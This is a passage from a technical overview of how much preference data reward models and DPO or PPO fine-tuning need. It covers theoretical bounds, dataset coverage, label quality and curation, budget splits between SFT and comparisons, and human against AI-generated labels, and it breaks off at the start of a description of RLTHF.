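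These factors don't apply to every sample-size estimate, because the Bradley-Terry formula already treats choices as random. If 84% of annotators prefer one response and 16% the other, two of them will agree 73% of the time even if neither makes a mistake. The bound above already allows for that disagreement, so multiplying it by 2.2 would count the same randomness twice.

The calculation also fails when people want different things. Suppose 60% of annotators like detail and 40% like brevity. Two annotators would agree 52% of the time, and the formula calls for 25 times as many labels. The extra labels would only measure the 60% more precisely, because neither preference is the right answer. Liu, Shi and Sun treat this as a choice of target, since a team could aim for the average preference, one group's preferences or a separate model for each user.

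Shared mistakes instead lower the formula's estimate of how many extra labels are needed. If all the annotators are fooled by confident but false answers, their agreement is high and the estimate is low, but more labels from the same people would repeat the mistake.

Unequal skill among annotators also changes the number of comparisons needed. If half the annotators in a pool are perfect and half guess, two random members agree 62.5% of the time, so the formula gives four times as many comparisons as a pool of perfect annotators would need. A team that could identify the guessers and ignore their labels would need only twice as many, and removing the guessers from the pool would eliminate that increase too.

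### Why old comparisons lose value

A small average error over the dataset doesn't guarantee a good model. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which always picking the highest-scoring one falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. Picking the top score favours responses whose scores are too high by chance, often those with few comparisons. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty makes the shortfall shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues see the penalty for moving away from the reference model as a practical version of the same idea.

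Coverage is how well the data represent the responses that matter. If a type of answer makes up 1 in 1,000 of the SFT model's responses, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, or 20,000 responses, would include about 20 of that type. If training then raises its share to 20%, a new dataset of the same size sampled from the trained model would include about 4,000.

Old comparisons may also cover differences that no longer appear in the model's responses. If an early model often ignored the question, many of its comparisons show that people prefer an answer to no answer. Once the model always answers, its responses differ in accuracy or tone, and the old pairs provide little information about which response is better. They remain useful to the extent that the same features still separate good responses from bad ones.

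Pukdee and colleagues use a quantity called connectivity, which is low when two reward models could agree closely on the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs. Their theory also involves the margin, the gap between two responses' scores, because a small estimation error can reverse only a narrow gap. To test both, they trained a scoring layer on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. All the test pairs came from UltraFeedback, with new labels from a separate reward model.

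| Training data | Learned score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The same number of comparisons gave accuracies 8 points apart. The first two datasets emphasise safety, while the test covers general instructions. Four datasets are too few to establish the theory. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of matching the test, but that advantage is what matters to a team choosing public data.

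### DPO against a reward model with fresh samples

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO and PPO need different coverage, even though they can use the same comparisons. DPO's guarantee requires the reference model to cover every response that any candidate model might produce. For methods such as PPO, which use a reward model and fresh samples, the reference model has to cover only the responses of models within a limited distance of it.

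DPO can fail to penalize a model for giving responses that nobody has judged. Suppose the reference model gives two responses 50% each and never produces a third, and annotators compare only the first two. If their comparisons imply an ideal split of 60%, 40% and 0%, a model with 57%, 38% and 5% has the same DPO loss, because the ratio between the first two responses is the same. PPO would sample the third response during training, and the penalty for departing from the reference model would drive its probability back to zero. This works as long as the reward model's scores are bounded, which teams can ensure by clipping them.

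In the general result, both methods' shortfalls are proportional to the square root of the mean squared error in the scores, multiplied by a coverage factor:

$$\text{DPO: } O\!\left(C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right) \qquad \text{reward model with fresh samples: } O\!\left(C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Each factor is the largest ratio between a response's probability under a candidate model and under the reference model, and the local factor is never larger than the global one. For long responses the global factor is extremely large, because any particular 100-token text is very unlikely. The local factor can be very large too. The proof shows only that bad models can fit the DPO data perfectly, and training may not produce them. The result therefore gives a reason to expect DPO to drift more, but it doesn't predict how much.

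The fresh samples in this argument need no new labels, so they add only computing. Song and colleagues tested a less compute-intensive mixture, HyPO, which adds to DPO a penalty computed on the model's own unlabelled samples. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries 50.5% of the time, against 44.4% for DPO's. HyPO also diverged less from the reference model, at 49 against DPO's 69. Its win rate was below published PPO results, but it needed no reward model or value model.

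New labels on the model's current responses can improve coverage further. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) analyses combining a cheap existing dataset with costly new labels, and argues that the existing data reduce the space left to explore with the new ones. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) treats coverage as changing during training. Its result for on-policy DPO applies once each batch of new comparisons exceeds a threshold that depends on coverage. This supports collecting comparisons in several rounds of reasonable size, but a team would have to know its coverage to calculate the threshold.

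### Ranking several responses

The 36 comparisons in a ranking of nine responses overlap, because once an annotator has put A above B and B above C, comparing A with C adds no information. A single comparison carries at most one bit. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the information in a full ranking of K responses as log(K!), which is 4.6 bits for four responses and 18.5 for nine.

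Noise lowers the value further. The standard extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings, the Plackett-Luce model, assumes that the annotator picks a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, and so on. For near-equal responses, the measure of information from the noise calculation makes one ranking worth

$$2\left(K - 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3} - \dots - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

independent comparisons. That is 3.8 for a ranking of four and 12.3 for a ranking of nine. Ranking can still save work, since 12 separate pairs would mean reading 24 responses instead of nine. The saving depends on annotators staying careful to the end of the list, and Zhu and colleagues cite advice to compare no more than seven options at once.

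All the comparisons in a ranking also share one prompt, so separate pairs spread over 12 prompts may be a better choice if the aim is to cover more topics.

The training loss affects how much of this information the reward model uses. Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that this method converges to the right answer, but that fitting the whole ranking at once is more efficient with enough data. In their simulations, the advantage was larger for rankings of nine items than for rankings of four. The simulations used three features, so they indicate the direction of the effect but not how large it would be for a language model.

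### Choosing which pairs to label

Active selection means using the current reward model to choose which comparisons annotators see next. Liu, Shi and Sun express the information in one comparison as the product of two factors. The first is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the annotator picks a given response, and it is largest at even odds. The second grows with the square of the difference between the responses' features. Comparing two nearly identical answers therefore gives almost no information, even though the odds are even, because their features hardly differ.

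How much a new comparison adds also depends on what the team has already collected. Suppose the answers differ in length in 1,000 comparisons, but differ in whether they give a source in only ten. One more comparison of length adds about 0.1% to what the team knows about length, while one more comparison of sourcing adds about 10% to what it knows about sources. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for pairs whose feature differences the existing data cover poorly.

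*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) shows that choosing prompts uniformly at random can waste comparisons. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) improves on earlier worst-case results with a bound that depends on the problem, and shows that its leading term is close to the best possible. Choosing prompts actively can therefore save many comparisons when the pool consists of near-duplicates, but few when it already covers the important differences.

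Selecting pairs with even odds can also waste money. The odds may be even because the reward model is uncertain or because people disagree, and in the second case more labels won't resolve the disagreement. Hard pairs aren't always better, either. In simulations by Pukdee and colleagues, choosing rejected responses that were extremely good or extremely bad lowered connectivity, and low connectivity was associated with poor accuracy. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) applies the same two measures, margin and connectivity, to pairs that include the best of several sampled responses. Some of these designs preserve the correct ranking but still change how quickly a reward model can learn it.

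The most adaptive methods are also harder to use in practice, because each comparison is selected using the answers to earlier ones, while annotation usually runs in batches. A team can select a batch of comparisons at a time, which loses some of the benefit but fits its existing annotation process.

### Limits for large neural networks

Pukdee and colleagues trained only a scoring layer on the frozen features of Llama 3.1 8B. This is close to the setting that Zhu and colleagues analyse, so the experiment is a useful check on the main bound. The learned score gaps were about 11 for UltraFeedback. The bound is almost 60 trillion comparisons with that value as the reward range, 4,096 features, C equal to 1 and a target error of 0.5. The experiment used 10,000 comparisons and reached 82% accuracy. Accuracy is an easier target than precise scores, and the learned gaps may exceed the true ones,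 but the bound is clearly not a useful estimate of the total number of comparisons needed.

More general theorems don't assume linearity, but their guarantees are weaker. Pukdee and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers neural networks, but its limit on the squared error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Halving the root-mean-square error could therefore take 16 times as many comparisons, instead of four times as many. Real networks may do much better, since this is a worst case and pretraining has already given them useful features. Pretraining is probably the main reason that tens of thousands of comparisons can be enough, but none of these bounds measures how much it helps.

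The link from the reward model to the finished language model is even weaker. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* leaves open how the reward model's performance affects the final model. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that the relationship is unlikely to be simple, because training also favours responses that the reward model scores too highly. Two reward models with the same accuracy on held-out comparisons can therefore produce language models of different quality.

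## Experiments on how much preference data is enough

A reward model's quality only weakly predicts the finished model's quality, so an experiment can test the finished model directly. Researchers fine-tune one language model on different sets of comparisons, keep the other settings fixed and test the answers of each resulting model. The result applies to the models, tasks and judges in the experiment, which in most published work are models of up to 14 billion parameters, public datasets and automatic judges.

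### Example answers or comparisons

A team with a fixed labelling budget could skip comparisons and buy more example answers for SFT. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested that choice with more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and smaller models from the same families on 100 to 20,000 labelled examples of a single task. They used 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the examples for SFT and the rest for DPO. The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school maths problems. GPT-4o judged the first two against reference answers, and automatic checks scored the other two.

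The budget counts each example answer and each comparison as one unit. Prompts are free, and engineering costs the same for both methods. A budget of 10,000 units with 25% for SFT therefore means 2,500 example answers and 7,500 comparisons.

SFT alone did best below about 1,000 examples. Above that, scores tended to rise with the share of comparisons, as long as some SFT remained. On every task except instruction following, 1,250 example answers and 3,750 comparisons (25% SFT) did as well as 15,000 example answers and 5,000 comparisons (75% SFT). The larger set had more of both, so its balance can't fully explain why it did no better. Either the scores had levelled off or the extra SFT did some harm. Repetition may also have contributed in maths, where the SFT problems came from a public set of about 7,500, so 15,000 answers would have required reusing problems.

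Skipping SFT entirely worked badly in maths. When Raghavendra and colleagues trained the pretrained Llama model directly on 10,000 comparisons, its answers became longer and often rambled, averaging 568 characters compared with 457 in the training data. Using 1,000 of the 10,000 examples for SFT first reduced the average to 446 characters and improved maths results by 15 to 20%. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning the step-by-step format, which the pretrained model rarely used. A team that already runs SFT will usually have taught its model the format it needs, but it should write some example answers before collecting comparisons in a new one.

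The maths budgets leave out the cost of 1,000 example answers, which a real team would have to buy. The responses in the maths comparisons came from a Llama model that had already had SFT on these answers, so even the runs with no SFT in their budget relied on them.

### How much the split matters

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, extend this work to newer models and test how far a team can move from the best split before scores drop much. They use the same label-counting method and five splits, with budgets of up to 15,000 examples and Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. A split is near-optimal if its score is within a chosen tolerance of the best split's score. With a tolerance of 10%, near-optimal splits covered 55 to 75% of the possible range on most tasks. Their main analysis starts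 at 5,000 examples because results below that were noisy, so it provides little evidence about the 1,000-example threshold.

A good split reduced the data needed by three-quarters in one study and hardly mattered in the other. These results can both be right if the score rises very little with more data. When four times as much data raises the score by only a few percent, a poor split that lowers it by a few percent has the same effect as losing most of the data.

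A 10% tolerance is also generous. In the UltraMix experiments described below, a Llama model averaged 50.1 after SFT and 54.0 after DPO on the best existing dataset. SFT alone reached 93% of the higher score, so a team using a 10% tolerance could have concluded that it needed no comparisons. A 5% tolerance would have ruled that out, and seems the better choice for a team that wants the gains from comparisons to justify their cost.

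Near-optimal splits carried over well from small models to larger ones. Wang and colleagues suggest testing the five splits on the smallest model in a family, keeping those within the tolerance and using their midpoint for the large model. In their runs on models from 1 to 8 billion parameters, this came within 5% of the larger model's best score in 94.3% of cases. In three settings where they also tested an even split, it came within 5% in only 20 to 60% of cases, compared with 90 to 95% for splits taken from the small models.

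The five small runs take about as much computing as one run on the 8-billion-parameter model, but they need more labels than the budget allows. With a budget of 10,000 labels, the all-SFT run uses 10,000 example answers and the all-DPO run uses 10,000 comparisons, so a team would have to buy 20,000 labels to test all five splits. Testing only the three middle splits still takes 15,000. The procedure therefore suits teams that can test with public data or have labels left over from an earlier project.

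Wang and colleagues also found that the near-optimal range generally widens as models grow. This is partly because they defined the tolerance as a percentage, so a 10% tolerance allows a drop of 8 points from a score of 80 but only 3 from a score of 30. When they fixed the tolerance in points instead, the range for Llama on maths narrowed as the models grew.

### When the two labels have different prices

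If example answers and comparisons have different prices, splitting the budget equally between them buys different numbers of each. Suppose a team has $10, spends half on each kind of label and pays $0.001 per comparison, which gets it 5,000 comparisons. If an example answer also costs $0.001, the team gets 5,000 of those too. If an example answer costs $0.005, it gets 1,000.

Wang and colleagues tested example answers at one, two, five and ten times the price of a comparison. As example answers became more expensive, a wider range of splits between the two came close to the best score. Raghavendra and colleagues also tested comparisons at five times the price of example answers. They conclude that comparisons are the better purchase after some initial SFT, unless the budget is small or example answers are much cheaper.

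It is unclear which case applies to human labels. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 per example answer and $0.0011 per comparison for labels from GPT-4o, a ratio of about 2 to 1. They estimate that the ratio for human labels is between 2 to 1 and 1 to 1. But the human prices they cite, $0.50 to $1.00 for an example answer and $0.67 for a comparison, give a range of 1.5 to 1 down to 0.75 to 1, and at the lower end a comparison costs more than an example answer. The two prices also come from different projects, so a team should get quotes for its own task before relying on either range.

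### More comparisons or better ones

Adding public comparisons without checking them does very little for a reward model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered about a million comparisons from more than 40 public sources, adding them over eight rounds. In one version, they trained on the pairs without checking them. In another, they kept only pairs whose labels passed a check by human annotators and by language models guided by human labels. A third version also included pairs that had failed the check, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The scores are averages over public benchmarks, most of which test whether a reward model picks the better response.

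| Training data | Start | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered pairs | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered pairs plus swapped ones | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The filtered set was smaller than the original at every round but did better. When Liu and colleagues added another 12 million unchecked pairs, the reward model did no better than the one they started with. They also trained a reward model on each of several dozen public datasets. The best single dataset gave an average of 69.4, compared with 68.9 for all of them together.

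More data still helped once the labels were good. The final 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 85.8 when trained on 26 million curated pairs, and 88.6 when the training data also included pairs from the 14 million discarded during curation, with their preference labels swapped.

Liu and colleagues also report that 1.8% of a 16-million-pair set, about 290,000 pairs, was enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. They measured this partway through one training run on curated data and did not train a separate model on only 290,000 pairs. The curation also drew on a much larger pool, so a team that buys 290,000 ordinary labels would probably get a weaker model.

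Annotators' working conditions also had a large effect. The same annotators labelled three similar subsets, and each subset was used to train a reward model that initially scored 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had notes on the type of task and the qualities of a good answer, and to 74.2 when they followed a strict protocol and could also use search engines and other tools. Checking facts takes time, so this last set of labels presumably cost more, but the difference in score is larger than the whole gain from eight rounds of unchecked pairs.

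Most of these results are scores for reward models, but Liu and colleagues also used several reward models to train language models with reinforcement learning, then tested the trained models on four chat benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.2 after SFT. Training with their earlier 8-billion-parameter reward model lowered the average to 31.6, so a team using it would have paid for the labels and the training and ended up with a worse model. The new reward model of the same size raised the average to 40.9. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 40.0 after SFT, 45.9 with the earlier reward model and 52.3 with the new one.

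### A smaller set for DPO

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison for DPO in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. They trained the same models on five public datasets with identical settings and averaged the results over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and instruction following. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.1 after SFT. DPO's gain over that score ranged from 0.1 points with a dataset of code comparisons to 3.9 with TuluDPO, the comparisons used to train Tülu 3.

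The code dataset raised the score on a programming test from 57.9 to 70.7, but the score on a test of science questions fell from 55.0 to 45.1. Neither change is visible in the average, so a team with a specialised purpose should look at the separate scores.

To find bad pairs, Djuhera and colleagues scored every response with an independent reward model. The response recorded as preferred scored higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs in the four datasets that were not specifically about code. Some of the mismatches will be errors by the reward model, and others will be close calls. The researchers then built a new set, UltraMix, from pairs with a clear prompt and a preferred response that scored both high and above the rejected one.

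The first version had 170,000 pairs and gave Llama an average score of 54.2, compared with 54.0 for TuluDPO, which has roughly 270,000 pairs. The first version did worse on code and instruction following, so the researchers added 17,000 maths and code pairs, which raised the average to 55.4. Adding another 3,000 pairs on information seeking and reasoning raised it to 56.0. These 3,000 pairs made up less than 2% of the set and their prompts were only of average quality, which suggests that the strict filter had removed kinds of task that were still useful for training.

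UltraMix, the final set of 190,000 comparisons, beat TuluDPO by 1.1 to 2.5 points on all eight models that Djuhera and colleagues tested. This is good evidence that a smaller set can do better, although UltraMix was drawn from a larger pool of five datasets. The researchers also added data in response to weak scores on the same benchmarks they used to measure the improvement, so part of the gain may not carry over to other tests.

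### Choosing pairs by the gap in quality

A team can generate many responses to each prompt and use a reward model to pick which two to compare. The usual method takes the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that with this method, going from 5 to 200 responses per prompt did not steadily improve any of four Llama and Mistral models, and sometimes lowered the win rate.

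They then picked seven responses to each prompt by score: the lowest, the highest, the one nearest the average, and the four nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven responses make 21 possible pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained each of the four models on every one. They measured the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length.

The best pairs usually combined a chosen response two standard deviations above the average with a rejected one two standard deviations below it. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points above the usual method. When the rejected response was one standard deviation above the average, nearly as good as the chosen one, the win rate was only 34.6%. Pairing the highest and lowest responses produced the lowest training loss but not the best models, so the DPO loss was again a poor guide to model quality.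 The result also fits simulations by Pukdee and colleagues, in which extremely bad rejected responses made the data less informative.

For practical use, Xiao and colleagues take the best of all the responses as chosen and the worst of five as rejected. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the point two standard deviations below the average, but if scores are normally distributed, it is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below. The exact position probably matters less than having a clear gap between the chosen and rejected responses and avoiding the very worst text.

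A reward model produced all the labels in this experiment, so generating 200 responses took computing but no annotator time. A team can also save human labels by using an existing reward model to discard pairs with very small score gaps before annotators see them. This is risky because a small gap may mean that the reward model's scores don't reflect a difference people care about.

### New prompts and the model's own responses

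Tülu 3 (2024) tested two other ways to enlarge a DPO dataset. Adding comparisons on new prompts improved the model much more than adding response pairs for the same prompts. This agrees with the theory, in which comparisons that share a prompt provide overlapping information. Including responses from the model being trained also helped, although later recipes such as Olmo 3 did without them.

The advice on prompts has held up better. Raghavendra and colleagues used different prompts for SFT and DPO after early experiments gave weaker results when the same prompts were used for both. A team that can afford 5,000 comparisons should therefore spread them over close to 5,000 prompts, preferably ones that its SFT data doesn't contain.

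### A very small dataset

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, tried DPO with far fewer pairs. They trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. In each pair, Shakespeare's continuation was the chosen response and the model's was the rejected one. They had only 131 sonnets for training, from which they built three sets of pairs. The first had 97 pairs, the second had 65 pairs from sonnets that SFT had not used, and the third had 325 pairs that reused those 65 sonnets with several rejected responses each.

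Feng and Yang tested DPO on the sonnets and on a second task, deciding whether two questions meant the same thing. They describe its gains over good SFT as small and dependent on the task. On the second task, the model had 283,000 labelled examples, but DPO after SFT raised accuracy only from 89.87% to 90.05%, with a single run of each. This suggests that a shortage of data isn't the only reason the gains are small.

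The comparisons in both tasks added little new information. In the question task, the chosen response was the correct label and the rejected one was the wrong label, so each pair repeated what the model had already learned from SFT. In the sonnet task, the chosen response was the text that SFT trains the model to imitate. A team can produce such pairs for free by pairing its SFT answers with its model's outputs, but it may gain less from them than from new judgements between two plausible responses.

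The experiment is weak evidence about larger models. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the DPO loss Feng and Yang give has no reference model. Their result is still consistent with the finding that a few hundred labels are better used for SFT.

### PPO against DPO

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the best-known test of the two algorithms, Ivison, Wang and colleagues varied the comparisons, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts one at a time. Better comparisons made the largest difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Using PPO instead of DPO added up to 2.5% in maths and 1.2% in general domains. A larger reward model improved maths by up to 5% but did little elsewhere.

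Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study by Li, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), as evidence that the ranking of algorithms can reverse as models grow. If so, a team can't choose between DPO and PPO by testing them on a 1-billion-parameter model, though it may be able to choose its data split that way.

The findings on budgets depend less on the algorithm. Wang and colleagues saw the same broad pattern when they replaced DPO with GRPO, though with more variation between runs. Raghavendra and colleagues saw it with KTO, which learns from responses marked good or bad.

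The experiments on data quality also support fixing the data first. With DPO and its settings unchanged, the choice of public dataset changed Llama's benchmark average by nearly 4 points, and the choice of pairs changed its AlpacaEval win rate by more than 13 points. With reinforcement learning, replacing one 8-billion-parameter reward model with another changed Llama's chat average by 9 points. These scores are on different scales, so the changes can't be ranked precisely, but all three changes are larger than the advantage Ivison and colleagues found for PPO. A team that already has DPO working would probably gain more from checking a sample of its labels than from building a PPO pipeline.

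### Starting quantities

For a single, well-defined task, a team could reasonably start by buying 3,000 to 5,000 comparisons, each on a different prompt. This range includes the 3,750 comparisons in the smaller successful budget of Raghavendra and colleagues. The team also needs at least several hundred example answers for the same task, which it may already have from SFT. If it can afford fewer than 1,000 labels in total, the experiments suggest that all of them should be example answers.

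A general assistant needs much wider coverage. The strongest DPO sets in the experiments had 190,000 to 270,000 pairs, and few teams could pay people to label that many. A team could more realistically start from a curated public set and add a few thousand comparisons for its own use. No experiment here tests that combination directly, but the last 3,000 pairs in UltraMix suggest that a small, well-targeted addition can help.

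A particular team could need more or less data than these quantities. Both budget studies trained and tested on the same kind of task, which makes the data look more effective than it would be on varied requests from users. Both also used LoRA to reduce computation. In Feng and Yang's question task, full fine-tuning reached 89.2% accuracy after three passes and the best LoRA setting reached 86.3%. That was SFT on a very small model, so the result may not apply to DPO on a large one, but a team that trains all the weights could need a different amount of data.

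Automatic judges add further uncertainty, and small test sets give noisy results whether people or models do the judging. On 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a difference of 2 points between two data sizes may be due to chance.

A team can test whether it has enough comparisons for its own task by training on random subsets of them. With 4,000 comparisons, it would run DPO on 1,000, 2,000 and all 4,000, starting from the same SFT model each time, and have people compare the resulting models' answers to the same unseen prompts. If the answers improve clearly between 2,000 and 4,000, buying another 4,000 is probably worthwhile. If they don't, the team should read a sample of the labels and look for missing kinds of prompt before ordering more.

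## Experiments on human labels against AI labels

In many of the experiments on data size, a language model or a reward model chose the better response. If these choices are good enough, a team can do without human comparisons for much, perhaps all, of its data.

Researchers have compared human and AI labels in two ways. Some keep the prompts and responses from a human preference dataset and have a model choose between the responses. Others also have models write the prompts and responses, so a better result may come from better text rather than better labels.

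### What the same money buys

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested human comparisons against synthetic ones at equal dollar budgets. They trained three pretrained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, on two tasks: helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts. Each run used SFT on the chosen responses, then DPO on the full comparisons.

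The human comparisons came from public datasets, and the researchers priced them at $1.30 each. To make the synthetic comparisons, they had an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model write prompts as randomly drawn personas, then produce two responses to each prompt. Qwen 3 32B judged every pair 32 times with the responses in random order, and the majority verdict became the label. Each synthetic comparison cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarisation.

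At those prices, $1,000 buys about 769 human comparisons or 98,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness. Repeated judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 cost of the full synthetic helpfulness set. Judging each pair only twice, once in each order, would have cut the price to about 0.08 cents per comparison but made the labels somewhat noisier.

Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, judged each trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts against answers that human annotators had preferred. On helpfulness, most of the gain from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent. The win rates of Llama and Qwen then levelled off, and Olmo's fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000.

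The best human-labeled dataset was HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared assistant responses under written guidelines. With up to $1,000 of this data, all three models stayed close to their starting performance. With $13,000 of it, or 10,000 comparisons, Llama and Qwen beat their best results from synthetic data, but Olmo did not. Banerjee and colleagues did not test HelpSteer3 between those two budgets, so the crossover for Llama and Qwen could come anywhere in that range.

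On summarisation, human comparisons never matched synthetic data. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. Qwen could already summarise before training, with a win rate of 41%. Its win rate fell to 20% with 230 human comparisons, recovered with about 6,000 and reached 53% with 12,000. A team whose model already does a task reasonably well should be wary of training it on a first batch of only a few hundred human comparisons.

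Banerjee and colleagues think the quality of the synthetic data limited the results, since one small model wrote every response and one judge labelled every pair. They also found an easily measured warning sign, the share of responses that stop mid-sentence. For Olmo, this share rose from 5.5% to 17.5% as the helpfulness win rate fell. A sharp rise is a good reason to run a full evaluation, although a steady share doesn't prove that more training is safe.

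### Mixtures and votes from Reddit

Splitting the budget between human and synthetic comparisons did not help. A human comparison for helpfulness costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one, so the two are similar in number only when nearly the whole budget goes to human comparisons. With $13,000, spending 95% on human comparisons buys 9,500 of them and leaves enough for 64,000 synthetic ones, while spending 99% buys 9,900 and leaves enough for 12,700.

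Banerjee and colleagues tested splits across that range. Nearly every mixture had a lower average win rate than the better source alone. For Llama on summarisation, the mixtures scored 52 to 56%, below either source alone. This is evidence against pooling two dissimilar datasets in one run. A team might still do better by having people correct particular labels, or by training on synthetic data first and human data afterwards.

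Training on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) made all three models worse than their untrained baselines. In SHP, a Reddit comment counts as preferred to another on the same post if it scored higher despite appearing later. The researchers had already restricted the dataset to four question-and-answer forums, one pair per post, and pairs with a large difference in score. Anthropic's HH-RLHF did better than SHP but worse than HelpSteer3, even though the test prompts came from the same source as HH-RLHF.

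### How far the budget result carries

Most teams would probably see smaller early gains, because these models were pretrained but had not been through SFT. The first few hundred dollars therefore also paid for teaching them to answer in the expected form, which a team that runs SFT has already done.

The two sources also differ in their prompts and responses. The human summarisation data date from 2020, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic summaries. Since SFT imitates the chosen responses, weaker responses would limit the model however good the human labels were.

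Two of the researchers checked the judge by labelling 50 test comparisons per task. The judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time on helpfulness, and 78% and 66% on summarisation. With only 50 comparisons, each rate has a standard error of 6 or 7 points. The researchers agreed with each other on only 60% of the summarisation comparisons, so the check is weak evidence of which summaries people in general would prefer.

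The judge's instructions for summaries may also have favoured the models trained on synthetic data. Length and format came first. The judge was to prefer a shorter, cleaner summary, even if it covered less, over one that repeated text, included stray commentary or was longer than the post. Summaries averaged 92 tokens from models trained on synthetic data and 213 from models trained on human data. Many users would share these priorities, but a team that cares more about coverage could get a different ranking.

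The human price is an estimate based on a project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 conversations. Real prices vary widely, but this hardly affects the comparison at small budgets. Synthetic data had delivered most of its gain by $400, and 10,000 human comparisons would fit that budget only if they cost 4 cents each. The quality of the generator matters more, because a stronger one could raise the maximum gain from synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues leave that to future work.

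### The same responses with different labels

An older experiment isolates the effect of the labels better. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues tested reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They kept the prompts and responses from public human-labeled datasets and had a large version of Google's PaLM 2 relabel them. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a small PaLM 2 model. People judged the results.

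| Measure | SFT | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, win rate against SFT | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue, win rate against SFT | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue, share of harmless responses | 64% | 76% | 88% |

On the first two tasks, the differences between human and AI labels were not statistically significant, and people had no clear preference when they compared the two trained models directly. This was true even though the reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately, at 74% against 79% on summarisation and 68% against 76% on helpfulness.

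When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries in a pair, the largest PaLM 2 labeler still picked the same position 18% of the time, and the smallest did so 56% of the time. They therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. A detailed prompt that asked for reasoning raised the AI labels' agreement with people's from 76% to 78%, and people preferred the resulting model's summaries 59% of the time.

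Combining human and AI labels did not improve results here either. The model trained on both beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the model trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

Lee and colleagues also tried SHP and, after correcting for length, saw no meaningful improvement over SFT with labels from either people or PaLM 2. So the Reddit votes can't be the only problem, and forum comments may be poor material for training an assistant. SHP did better than HH-RLHF in the experiment by Pukdee and colleagues, but they tested only reward models.

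A team that uses reinforcement learning can skip the comparisons. In a variant of the experiment, PaLM 2 rated each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the rating served as the reward. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from SFT 74% of the time. This method removes the labelling stage, but the judge model has to run at every training step.

These models are three years old, and ordinary annotators can do both tasks. AI judges have become far cheaper since. Lee and colleagues estimated that a human label cost 67 cents and an AI label, which took two judgements, cost 6 cents. Based on Banerjee and colleagues' figures, a single AI judgement in the helpfulness set cost about 0.03 cents.

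### Sending only some comparisons to people

Buying more AI labels reduces random error but doesn't remove bias. Liu, Shi and Sun describe AI feedback as replacing the probability that people prefer a response with the probability that a model prefers it. Suppose people prefer the longer of two answers 60% of the time and the model prefers it 70% of the time. With 98,000 labels, the random error in the model's rate is 0.15 percentage points, but the rate is still 10 points higher than people's. Hybrid schemes use a small number of human labels to correct such errors.

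*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find the AI labels most likely to be wrong.

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
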